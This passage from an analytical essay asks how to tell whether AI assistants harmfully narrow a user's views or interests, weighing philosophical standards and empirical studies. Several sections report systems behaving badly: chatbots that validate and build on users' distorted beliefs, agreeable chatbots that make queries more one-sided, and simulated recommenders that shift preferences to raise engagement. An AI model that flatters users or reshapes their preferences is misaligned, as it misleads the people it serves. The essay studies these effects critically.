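People in a bubble and people in an echo chamber tend to respond differently to contrary evidence. Suppose someone shows the teacher figures suggesting that rents rose because his town had stopped building houses. If he was in a bubble, he may admit he didn't know and reconsider, but if he was in an echo chamber, he may decide that the council's statisticians are part of the scheme. Nguyen describes belief systems in which people are told to expect disagreement, so that hearing it increases their trust in whoever predicted it. More varied news could therefore help the teacher if he is in a bubble but make things worse if he is in an echo chamber.

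Nguyen is describing communities, and a teacher alone with an assistant isn't a community. The assistant also doesn't discredit anyone by answering "probably" and "a little." If the teacher distrusts the council's figures, he may well have learned to do so elsewhere. But Nguyen also warns against the kind of double counting that Qiu and colleagues modeled, and likens it to checking a newspaper story by reading more copies of the same paper. If the assistant merely repeats an opinion it has stored from the teacher, it likewise gives him no independent support for that opinion.

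The strongest reason to care about the quality of someone's inquiry is that they need it to correct their other mistakes, including mistakes about what is good for them. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." The historian can meet this standard while asking only about Baltic towns, as long as she keeps looking for documents that would disprove her theory.

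Curiosity alone is not enough. Philosophers who treat curiosity as an intellectual virtue, such as Lani Watson, generally expect a curious person to want worthwhile knowledge. The teacher asks many questions, but none is likely to reveal his initial mistake. Nguyen gives a stronger example, a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber. The teenager eagerly looks for new sources, checks whether experts are reliable and gains confidence in theories whose predictions come true. This leads the teenager further from the truth, because the beliefs used to check the experts are wrong.

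The main objection to this standard is that refusing to consider other views is sometimes right. In *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, Battaly defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. It is normally a vice, but Battaly argues that it can be a virtue in an epistemically hostile environment, such as the one in Orwell's *1984*, where a ministry spreads lies. Someone who already knows the truth may preserve that knowledge by refusing to engage. Suppose a woman has read the good evidence on a vaccine and then stops reading forum posts that call it poison. She sees fewer views, but she is less likely to form false beliefs.

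An environment can also be hostile through neglect, and it can be hostile for some people but not others. The gardener was in a mild version of such an environment in 2024, and she was right to ignore an assistant that gave her bad answers. Battaly's definition of closed-mindedness covers only relevant options, so the programmer isn't closed-minded when she declines to discuss horoscopes while fixing a database.

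But people in an echo chamber also think the outside world is hostile. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to regard most people as corrupt and untrustworthy. The same attitude would mislead someone in a healthier society, even if they reasoned just as carefully. Whether the teacher's distrust is a vice therefore depends on whether the council is honest about rents, which his conversations can't settle.

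### Changing course at a reasonable cost

A third standard is whether the person could still change course without too much difficulty or loss. It is appealing because nobody has to decide which life is best for someone else. People are often wrong about what will suit them, and a mistake does less damage if they can leave it behind. The standard also explains what seems wrong with the willing addict's situation. Frankfurt says the addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him to act whether or not he wanted it to.

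A narrowing can be harder to reverse than it looks. The teacher can type a question about cooking in ten seconds, but changing his mind about immigration could be much harder. Nguyen suggests that leaving an echo chamber may take a "social epistemic reboot," in which people suspend their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by tentatively trusting all sources. Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi, was a star of white nationalist talk radio as a teenager. At college, a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

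Black's story also illustrates Nguyen's distinction between whether a way out exists and whether a person can reasonably be expected to find it. Black always had a way out, but he might never have taken it without Stevenson. A button that shows opposing views would give someone in a bubble an easy way out, but it might not get someone out of an echo chamber.

Skills make changing fields hard in a different way. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola discusses the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses the need to plan their training and recruitment well. The historian has spent decades learning to read the letters of medieval merchants, and she would need years to become as good at Roman law, however helpful her assistant was.

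Her case is also the main objection to this standard. The years of study that made it hard for her to leave the subject also made her good at it. If making something harder to leave always counted as harm, apprenticeships and marriages would be harmful too. Frankfurt's willing addict raises a related doubt. Frankfurt holds that the addict takes the drug freely, even though he has no alternative, because he wants to have the desire that moves him to take it. Someone who would choose the same life anyway may not lose much when the alternatives disappear.

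How much a person can reasonably give up for a commitment therefore depends on what it gives them and how likely they are to regret it. Suppose the historian has a one-in-twenty chance of coming to hate her subject, and would then lose ten good years by being stuck with it. The expected loss is half a year, which thirty years of absorbing work easily outweigh. With an even chance of regret, the expected loss would be five years, and she would have a strong reason to keep up a second interest.

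### What other people gain or lose

Mill also argued that society benefits from "different experiments of living," because people can learn from the results of lives unlike their own. A very narrow life can be one of these experiments. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) uses a mathematical model to make a related argument about science. If every scientist chooses the most promising method and it fails, the whole community fails, because nobody tried the others.

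In one version of the model, N people choose between two methods. If n of them use the first, its chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), and the second method's chance is p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n))). Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would have with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. It is highest when moving one more person either way would make no difference:

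p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n))

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose 20 researchers want to know why people abandoned a Baltic town. They can study tax rolls, with p₁ = 0.5, or pollen from a nearby lake, with p₂ = 0.3, and k is 0.1. The formula gives n ≈ 12.6 for the number who should study tax rolls. With 13 researchers on tax rolls and 7 on pollen, the chance of success is about 51 percent, compared with 43 percent if everyone studies tax rolls. Yet a researcher who compared only the merits of the two methods would always choose tax rolls.

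Kitcher shows that ambition can help to solve this problem. Suppose the person who finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. As more people work on the tax rolls, each person's chance of winning falls, so some switch to pollen. They settle with 16 people on the tax rolls and 4 on pollen, which gives the community about a 50 percent chance of success. However, the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page describes work by Ryan Muldoon and a colleague in which slightly weaker assumptions led to qualitatively different behavior. Kitcher's model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a mixture of specialists can help than to the claim that rewards will produce the right mixture.

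The benefit in the model comes from differences between people, so each specialist can be as narrow as the historian. But if an assistant advised all 20 researchers to study tax rolls, the community would lose some of that benefit, even if this was the best advice for each of them individually and nobody's range of topics had narrowed.

The objection to this standard is that what helps the community may be bad for the person. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift, although geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for his persistence, even if it was irrational for du Toit himself. If the theory had been false, he might have spent much of his career on a mistake for other people's benefit. Strictly speaking, then, effects on others can't show that a narrowing harmed the person, though they can give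 other people a reason to welcome it or complain about it.

Du Toit did work that other geologists could examine, and in Kitcher's model people can recognize a correct answer when someone finds it. The teacher might see himself as another du Toit, alone in defending an unpopular truth, but he isn't collecting rent records or testing his theory against them. Other people get only his conclusions, perhaps through his vote or his arguments at council meetings, and if he is wrong about who raised the rents, some of his neighbors will get the blame.

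### Where the standards agree and divide

| Person | Approval on reflection | Contrary evidence | Changing course | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Approves | Finds out when her code fails | Easy | Probably gain |
| Historian | Approves | Good, if she looks for it | Costly | Probably gain |
| Teacher | May approve now, but might not have a year ago | Poor | Easy in a bubble, hard in an echo chamber | May lose |
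| Gardener | Approves, on old information | Right to stop in 2024, perhaps wrong now | Easy, if she learns of a reason | Little effect |

The programmer's narrowing is not harmful by any of the four standards, as long as she still has her doctor. The historian does badly on only one, the difficulty of changing course. That seems a weak reason to call her narrowing harmful, because she approves of the work, still tests her ideas and is probably useful to others. It would be a stronger reason if she had begun to want to leave.

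The choice of standard matters most for the teacher. His narrowing is harmless if his present approval is enough, but harmful if he has to be able to weigh contrary evidence, however much he enjoys his evenings. The second judgment is more convincing because his approval depends partly on his beliefs about the council. If he learned that they were false, he might no longer want to spend his evenings this way. But he might also study the housing figures, accept that he had been wrong about the rents, and still find immigration the most important subject in politics. His narrowing would then be harmless by both standards, even if 70 percent of his conversations were still about immigration.

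Whether the narrowing harmed the gardener depends on facts outside her history. If she has a good doctor, she has lost little by any of the standards. If she doesn't, she may be worse off even though she approves of her choice, had good reasons for it and could reverse it in a minute. She lacks a reason to try again. If the assistant now answers health questions well, someone could tell her so, and she could ignore the news if she didn't need it.

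## Signs in the conversations that separate the two kinds

The gardener's history doesn't show whether she has a doctor. The teacher's conversations are more revealing because they show how he asks about rents, what he takes for granted, and whether he ever looks for another explanation. An analyst could examine five features of a history like his: the range of views within a topic, the form of the questions, progress in the subject, the style of curiosity, and how much the person relies on the assistant's judgment instead of their own. An innocent habit can look like harmful narrowing on each of these features.

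### The range of views within a topic

An analyst can measure the range of views by the entropy of viewpoint labels. Suppose the teacher has ten conversations about why rents rose. Five are about newcomers, three about a lack of housebuilding and two about interest rates, so the entropy is 1.49 bits. A year later, nine out of ten are about newcomers and one is about housebuilding, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A real comparison would need several months of conversations from each period.

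Setting the range of views against the range of topics gives four cases:

| | Range of topics holds up | Range of topics falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Range of views holds up** | Broad use: someone asks about many subjects and explores several sides of each | Probable specialization: the historian asks only about Baltic towns but considers rival explanations |
| **Range of views falls** | Hidden viewpoint narrowing: someone asks about eight subjects but explores one side of each | Possible harmful narrowing: the teacher asks mostly about immigration and explores one side |

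A company that looked for trouble only among people whose topic entropy had fallen would miss everyone in the bottom left cell.

The analyst needs to label the questions and the answers separately, because if the teacher asks only about newcomers but the assistant keeps bringing up housebuilding, he still meets two views. The analyst also has to decide which positions count as different. The tree of related concepts that Qiu and colleagues used for value-laden topics could help.

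This measure works poorly for the programmer. She may consider three explanations for a slow database, find one is right, and stop asking about the other two. Her range of views falls because she has solved the problem. The measure would therefore work better if it left out questions that people can settle by trying an answer.

On contested questions, a debating student who has to argue one side for a month would look like the teacher, as would a lawyer preparing a client's case or the woman who had already read the good evidence on a vaccine. Other people hear opposing views every day from a spouse or a newspaper and use the assistant for something else.

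### Questions that assume their answers

The teacher first asked whether new arrivals had pushed up rents. He next asked why the council had let it happen, which assumed that they had. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests AI models using a scale of how strongly a query presupposes a claim. Level 0 wording is neutral ("Is it true that"), level 1 suggests some acceptance of the claim ("It seems reasonable to me that"), and level 2 treats it as established ("It is common knowledge that"). The teacher's first question is at level 0 and his second is at level 2. An analyst could track a person's average level over time, along with the share of conversations in which they ask for objections, such as the best argument against their own view.

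Specialists also take a lot for granted. When the programmer asks why her database locks up on certain nights, she assumes that it does, but she has the error logs to prove it. Assumptions that the person has checked, along with some requests to find faults in a plan, therefore suggest specialization. Harmful narrowing is more likely if the assumptions were doubtful when they first came up. The clearest case is one like the teacher's, where the assistant answers "probably" and the next question treats the answer as certain.

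*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) provides the best early evidence that chatbots encourage one-sided questions. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants stated their position, made at least three searches and wrote a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned each person a conventional search engine, a chatbot running on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic.

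The researchers labeled each query by whether it favored the person's existing view, then subtracted the percentage of queries against that view from the percentage in favor. The average difference was 1.5 points with conventional search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People made only about 3.5 queries each with the chatbots, so 15 points is roughly half a query per person.

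The extra one-sidedness went along with a difference in how people responded to new material, though it didn't make their opinions more extreme or their essays more one-sided. At the end, everyone rated two articles, one supporting their side and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, people who had used conventional search agreed with the supporting article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.79 points for people who had used the chatbot and 1.89 for those who had used the chatbot with links.

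In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao recruited 148 more people and gave them a chatbot biased either towards or against their views. The chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group.

| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of queries favoring the person's view | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Surplus of essay sentences favoring it | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
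| Change in attitude towards it (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it barely changed the questions. People noticed when the chatbot was against them, but those with the agreeing chatbot didn't rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral group rated theirs. Comparisons with the neutral group are weaker because the researchers had recruited it earlier for a different experiment, but this doesn't affect the large difference between the agreeing and opposing chatbots. If memory makes an assistant more agreeable, it may also make the user's questions more one-sided. Each session lasted only three or four queries, so the experiments can't show whether the effect builds up over a year.

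Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined a similar problem in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. Between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The lean correlated weakly with the person's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of those 713 said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so a one-sided question is weak evidence that someone doesn't want to learn.

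Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", to test whether the wording affects beliefs. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In another study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries. The groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. (The paper gives the difference for caffeine as 0.1, which is too small to fit the statistical significance it reports.) Wording can also affect choices. Of 346 students, 52 percent of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

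However, people's own wording explains only a small part of why they keep their beliefs. In a study of 751 people, those who rated caffeine one point healthier than others did before searching tended to rate it 0.64 points healthier afterwards if they had used their own search term, and 0.55 points healthier if they had used a balanced one. In the statistical analysis, the direction of the person's own term accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7 percent.

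The effect also depends on how the assistant answers. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots to answer questions about age and mental ability, one that gave the most relevant answer and one that gave a balanced view. Among 793 people, those who used the balanced chatbot ended up with more positive beliefs about aging (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful. The teacher's question about the council would be less worrying if the assistant's answer had returned to whether newcomers caused the increase.

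Later experiments have mostly tested related questions instead of repeating the design of Sharma, Liao and Xiao. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching for live events. People using chat searched fewer of three categories (music, sports, and arts and theater). They also made an average of 1.17 requests for things the catalog didn't contain, compared with 0.60 for people using filters and 0.36 for people using a hybrid. The paper's explanation is that people ask for what they believe is there. Few people have beliefs about live events that they need to defend, so chat may narrow a search even when people have no wish to avoid opposing views.

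Other evidence suggests that people have no general tendency to search for agreement. Bruns (2025), in *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations*, summarizes a conference talk in which Victoria Vziatysheva reported no sign that people's existing views shaped how they worded searches related to a Swiss referendum. This is consistent with the nearly balanced queries that Sharma, Liao and Xiao saw with conventional search, but less consistent with the correlations that Leung and Urminsky found.

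A person who moves from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore start asking more one-sided questions without becoming more one-sided. A full sentence often reveals an opinion that search terms like "rents immigration" do not. Zhu and colleagues found that people phrase requests differently for different kinds of task, most noticeably for social and emotional support, so a change of topic can also change the form of the questions. Someone who starts every request with "Explain why" will seem to assume the answer whatever the subject. Comparing the teacher's questions about immigration with his questions about recipes and travel would help detect such a habit.

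### Progress or the same question again

Learning usually changes what a person asks. An analyst could estimate each question's difficulty, as Anthropic did by estimating the years of schooling needed to understand a prompt. The analyst could also calculate a return rate, the share of questions that closely match one the person asked at least a month earlier. If 4 of the programmer's 40 coding questions in December match older ones, her return rate is 10 percent. Someone who keeps asking whether an old friend was to blame for a quarrel might have a rate of 75 percent.

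A person who is specializing would be expected to ask harder questions over time and seldom return to old ones, but harmful narrowing can look the same. Each of the teacher's questions is more specific than the one before, so this test would classify his history as benign.

Some of the most worrying conversations with AI develop in a similar way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, including 7,200 with at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, and grouped these into clusters by behavior. In most clusters, people built on beliefs that Claude had validated, and the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. People rarely tested those beliefs. In severe cases, they developed suspicions about one person or event into detailed accounts of surveillance by several groups.

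A better measure of progress is the share of questions whose answers could show that an earlier belief was wrong. The programmer's "Did the change stop the lockups?" counts, because the answer could be no. The teacher's question about which councillors gained doesn't, because he could be right about that and still wrong about the rents. Asking whether rents had risen as fast in similar towns with few newcomers would count. A language model could label questions this way, but people who know the subject would have to check its labels.

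Some people have good reasons to return to the same question. A club treasurer asks for help with the accounts every month, a language student revises the same verbs, and someone with a long illness asks about a symptom whenever it changes. A programmer whose job needs only simple scripts may never ask anything harder and may be happy with that. Rising difficulty can also mislead, since people may bring harder problems because a new model can solve them.

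### Hunters and busybodies

Studies of Wikipedia readers show why a tight focus is poor evidence of harm. In *Hunters, busybodies and the knowledge network building associated with deprivation curiosity* (2021), Lydon-Staley, Zhou and colleagues had 149 people explore Wikipedia for more than five hours over 21 days. They mapped each person's reading as a network of pages, linked by how similar the pages were. Busybodies, who move between distant subjects, have loose networks, while hunters, who pursue closely related ideas, have tight ones.

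The clustering coefficient is a common measure of tightness. Suppose a question about medieval tolls is linked to four others in the historian's history. If five of the six possible pairs among those four are also linked, the question's clustering coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. For a person with twenty hobbies, a question with four links might have only one linked pair among them, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. The average over all questions is the score for the whole history.

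Lydon-Staley and colleagues found that people with more deprivation curiosity, the urge to close gaps in one's knowledge, built tighter networks and returned more often to concepts they had already visited. A high return rate is therefore harder to interpret, because it can be a sign of strong curiosity.

The styles also appear outside the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, analyzed 482,760 readers from 50 countries or territories, across 14 languages. They again found hunters and busybodies, along with evidence for a third style, the dancer, which they associate with creative ways of producing knowledge.

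Task-fit specialization and harmful narrowing both predict a hunter's network, so this measure can't separate the programmer from the teacher. A busybody isn't necessarily safer, since someone can wander through a dozen unrelated conspiracy theories. Even a change of style may be innocent, as when a person with broad interests is buying a house and reads only about mortgages for a month. The curiosity studies are useful here mainly because they keep an analyst from counting focus itself as a fault.

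An assistant's suggestions complicate the comparison with Wikipedia. In the donated ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, people followed a suggestion from the model in 18.3 percent of exchanges and passed one up in 24.6 percent, so they accepted about 43 percent of the time when the model made one. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. If the assistant offers to list the councillors who own property and the teacher replies "yes", the next step is partly the assistant's choice. An analyst should count such steps separately, both in this comparison and when judging the form of the teacher's questions.

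### Handing over judgment

The programmer lets the assistant write much of her code, which is mostly a sensible division of labor. It would be different if she asked it whether to leave her husband and did whatever it said. *Who's in Charge?* offers a way to measure this difference. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, and the paper gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

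A person's real values rarely appear in a conversation, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. For each of the three forms of disempowerment, a language model rated a conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential might be mild if the assistant leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and severe if it confirms a delusion. For value judgments, it is mild if a person occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, and severe if they trust only its ethical guidance.

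The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, summarizes the rates as follows:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

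These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone with 500 conversations a year and average habits would have 7 to 11 mild ones on each scale, so a few in a history mean little. An analyst should look for a rising share, especially within the topic that has come to dominate.

The comparison has to be within topics, because the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential varies widely between them. It was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software. Suppose 90 percent of someone's conversations are about code and 10 percent are about relationships. If we treat the rate for code as zero, 0.8 percent of the history would be flagged. If half the conversations were about relationships a year later, 4 percent would be flagged, even if the person asked about both subjects exactly as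 before.

People who are specializing would be expected to hand over work but keep the decisions that depend on their values, while harmful narrowing would show up as more requests for verdicts and less disagreement with them. But a patient who follows good medical advice is also deferring, and so is someone who asks for an opinion after thinking a problem through alone. The researchers accept that deference can be appropriate, and a history often won't show how much thinking a person did beforehand.

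Over 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, that still allows a mild case to be rated moderate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The study found signs that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and against their values in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

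The most important limit for judging a history is that the researchers rated each conversation separately. They couldn't see whether a person who asked for one verdict in March was asking for ten a week by June, or detect narrowing like the teacher's if it developed across many conversations that each looked harmless.

### Scoring the programmer and the teacher

| Sign | Programmer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
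| Range of views | Little to measure, because she can test her answers | Concern: one explanation has crowded out the others |
| Form of questions | No concern: her assumptions have evidence behind them | Concern: he drops "probably" and never asks for objections |
| Progress | No concern: her questions get harder and could prove her wrong | Concern: his questions get more specific but test nothing |
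| Style of curiosity | Hunter, which settles nothing | Hunter, which settles nothing |
| Handing over judgment | No concern: she delegates technical work | Possible concern: depends on whether the answers challenge his premise |

The teacher's last score depends as much on the assistant as on him. The scale for beliefs covers failing to challenge a misperception, so the conversation might count as moderate if the assistant names councillors without mentioning that the effect on rents was uncertain. The rating would probably be lower if the assistant brought up the uncertainty each time, even if the teacher ignored it.

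His three or four concerns are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single habit, treating the first answer as settled, would produce all of them. Adding them up would count that habit several times. A journalist with solid proof that the council had misled the public could also get the same scores as the teacher if she had gathered the proof before she opened the assistant. The quality of her evidence separates her from someone with a closed mind, and the analyst would have to look for that elsewhere.

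The signs also relate mainly to one standard of harm, whether a person can weigh contrary evidence. They show little about whether the teacher approves of how he spends his evenings. A reader relying on them would probably miss the gardener, because once she stopped asking health questions, there were no later ones to examine.

### What validation would need

No published study has validated any of these signs on long histories with independently judged outcomes. The experiments on one-sided questions followed people through a single session. The Wikipedia studies measured how people explore but not whether it left them worse off, and *Who's in Charge?* judged conversations one at a time. Karnam and colleagues had long histories, but they reported on topics, relationships with ChatGPT and suggestions. Anthropic calls for interviews with users, analysis across sessions and randomized trials.

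A validation study would first have to choose a standard of harm. If the standard is whether people can weigh contrary evidence, interviewers could give each person a well-supported fact that conflicts with a belief about their main topic and see whether they engage with it. If the standard is whether people approve on reflection, interviewers could show them how their conversations had changed and ask whether they were glad. Users' ratings of the assistant would be a poor substitute for these tests. *Who's in Charge?* found that people rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

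The people judging the outcomes shouldn't see the conversations. If they read the teacher's one-sided questions, they might decide he was closed-minded because of them, and the sign would appear to predict an outcome it had helped define. The researchers should also fix the formulas for the signs in advance. They should apply them to conversations from an earlier period than the outcomes, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether one-sided questions came before a closed mind or after it.

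Such a study would also have to be large. Estimating within 10 percentage points what share of harmed people a sign detects takes about 96 harmed people, because 1.96 × √(0.25/96) ≈ 0.10. If one user in ten is harmed, researchers would need 960 histories. A sample of 300 histories, the number Karnam and colleagues collected, would include about 30 harmed people, for a margin of error of 18 points. The study should include plenty of historians, journalists and lawyers, because researchers using these signs are most likely to misjudge them. It would also need people who distrust researchers, though they are among the least likely to donate their conversations.

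## Tests that compare, remove or reverse the assistant's influence

The retired teacher may have wanted 70 percent of his conversations to be about immigration, or he may have wanted 40 percent and the assistant's memory and suggestions added the other 30 points. His history records only the total, so even a longer history wouldn't separate his own preference from the assistant's influence.

The parts also affect each other over time. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a recommender system (software that picks items such as songs or videos for each user) and a user whose tastes move towards whatever it recommends. The software is designed as if tastes were fixed, so it can't distinguish a taste it helped create from one that was always there. Similarly, what the teacher wants in December may depend on what the assistant told him in March.

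Separating a person's own preference from the recommender's influence takes a second measurement. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made one with automated YouTube accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of the videos a rule led to from that of the videos the person had watched, and treated the difference as the person's own preference.

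The experiment used 125 people's viewing histories, most of which included far-right content. For each history, one account copied the person's viewing while others followed recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Someone who had only the histories could easily have blamed the recommender for the partisan viewing.

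### Estimating how preferences would have developed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a counterfactual baseline before a company releases a new recommender. The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose. It represents a person's preferences, u, and an item, x, as lists of numbers. The item's value to the person is u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the teacher's preference is 0.8 for immigration and 0.2 for gardening, an article that is half about each is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 to him.

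Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method has to assume how they lead to choices. In the experiments, the probability of choosing an item rises with e^(βu·x), where a larger β means more predictable choices. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from their past options and choices, then uses that estimate to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.

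The network can then simulate the person using a recommender they have never used. It estimates the person's preferences today, takes a set of items from the new recommender, and draws a likely choice. It adds the items and the choice to the history, then repeats the process. Many runs give a range of paths the person's preferences might take.

Predicting how a person's preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag predicted paths that differ a lot from them. This lets them avoid defining bad changes. The crudest safe shift is no change at all, but people often change for good reasons, so a recommender that froze everyone's tastes would be a poor ideal. Another is the "natural preference shift", which is how preferences would develop if a person could see and consider everything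 available. No one can do that, so the researchers approximate it with a recommender that shows random items.

The distance between the two paths is:

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u(safe)]

Here x is the item the person chooses under the recommender being tested, u is the person's preferences at that point, and u(safe) is what those preferences would have been on the safe path. E is the average over possible outcomes, and the sum runs over time. Suppose the teacher comes to value immigration stories at 0.9, but would have valued them at 0.4 after seeing random items. Each immigration story he chooses adds 0.5 to the distance, so twenty add 10.

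This formula can miss the loss that matters most in a narrow history, which is an interest the person never develops. Suppose the teacher would have valued immigration stories at 0.9 either way, but random items would also have given him a love of gardening. He chooses no gardening items under the tested recommender, so the missing interest adds nothing to the distance. An analyst could detect this loss by also using both sets of preferences to score the items he would have chosen on the safe path.

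Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender that optimized for immediate engagement with two that planned ahead, one of which was penalized for moving them away from the safe shifts.

| Recommender | Value by the preferences people ended up with | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their natural preferences |
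|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items it recommended had negative value when judged by the preferences those people would otherwise have had.

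When the researchers had to rely on the neural network's estimates, they still ranked the recommenders correctly, although the network overestimated the manipulative one's combined score, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the experiment shows that the method can detect manipulation, but not that real recommenders manipulate people. Real people also change their preferences because they learn about the world, which the simulation left out.

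### What to compare an assistant with

A random recommender is a reasonable baseline for a feed, because a feed chooses what people see before they ask for anything. The teacher, however, starts each conversation himself. A random answer to a question about rents would be useless, and a random topic would replace his own choice of topic, which the baseline is supposed to reveal.

Random selection does suit the follow-up questions an assistant suggests. A company could choose them at random from a list of relevant ones and see whether people's next questions became more varied.

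Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulate unassisted choices more realistically in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. Their simulated shoppers and music listeners choose from a list in which 40 percent of the items are popular with everyone, 40 percent are the person's own past favorites, and 20 percent are unfamiliar. An analyst could build a similar list of topics for an assistant's user. But if the assistant helped to create the past favorites, the baseline would include its influence.

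For most purposes, a better baseline is the same assistant with one feature removed. Turning memory off isolates the effect of memory but leaves the assistant's general tendency to agree in place. Testing the effect of that tendency would require a comparison with a less agreeable model. Neither comparison shows what the teacher would have done without an assistant. A claim that the assistant narrowed someone therefore has to specify what the assistant is being compared with.

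Prediction is also harder for assistants than for feeds. Carroll and colleagues' method learns from the options people passed over, which a feed can record, but a chat history doesn't contain the questions the teacher considered but didn't ask.

### Adding and removing recommendations

Music services have tested personalization on a larger scale than anyone has tested it in assistants. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports a spring 2019 experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks, the app showed every user a row of ten podcasts. A randomly chosen group got suggestions based on their own music listening, and the rest got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9 percent.

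Personalization also made individual listening less diverse. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of podcast categories was 11.5 percent lower with personalization. The listeners with and without personalization weren't fully comparable, because personalization had attracted people who wouldn't otherwise have listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a fall of 11.3 percent. Part of the fall may be due to how podcasts are labeled, since a show with four category labels counts as more diverse than a show with one.

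Averaged over all users, entropy was 21 percent higher with personalization, because anyone who streamed nothing had an entropy of zero. A study of assistants could have the same problem. If memory leads more people to keep using an assistant, a comparison of the remaining users will mix memory's effect on each person with its effect on who stays.

After the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly and some disappeared. This suggests that people can recover from a brief narrowing once its cause is gone. The result is weak evidence about recovery after a year with an assistant, because the experiment lasted two weeks and the row of podcasts went away as soon as someone streamed or followed one.

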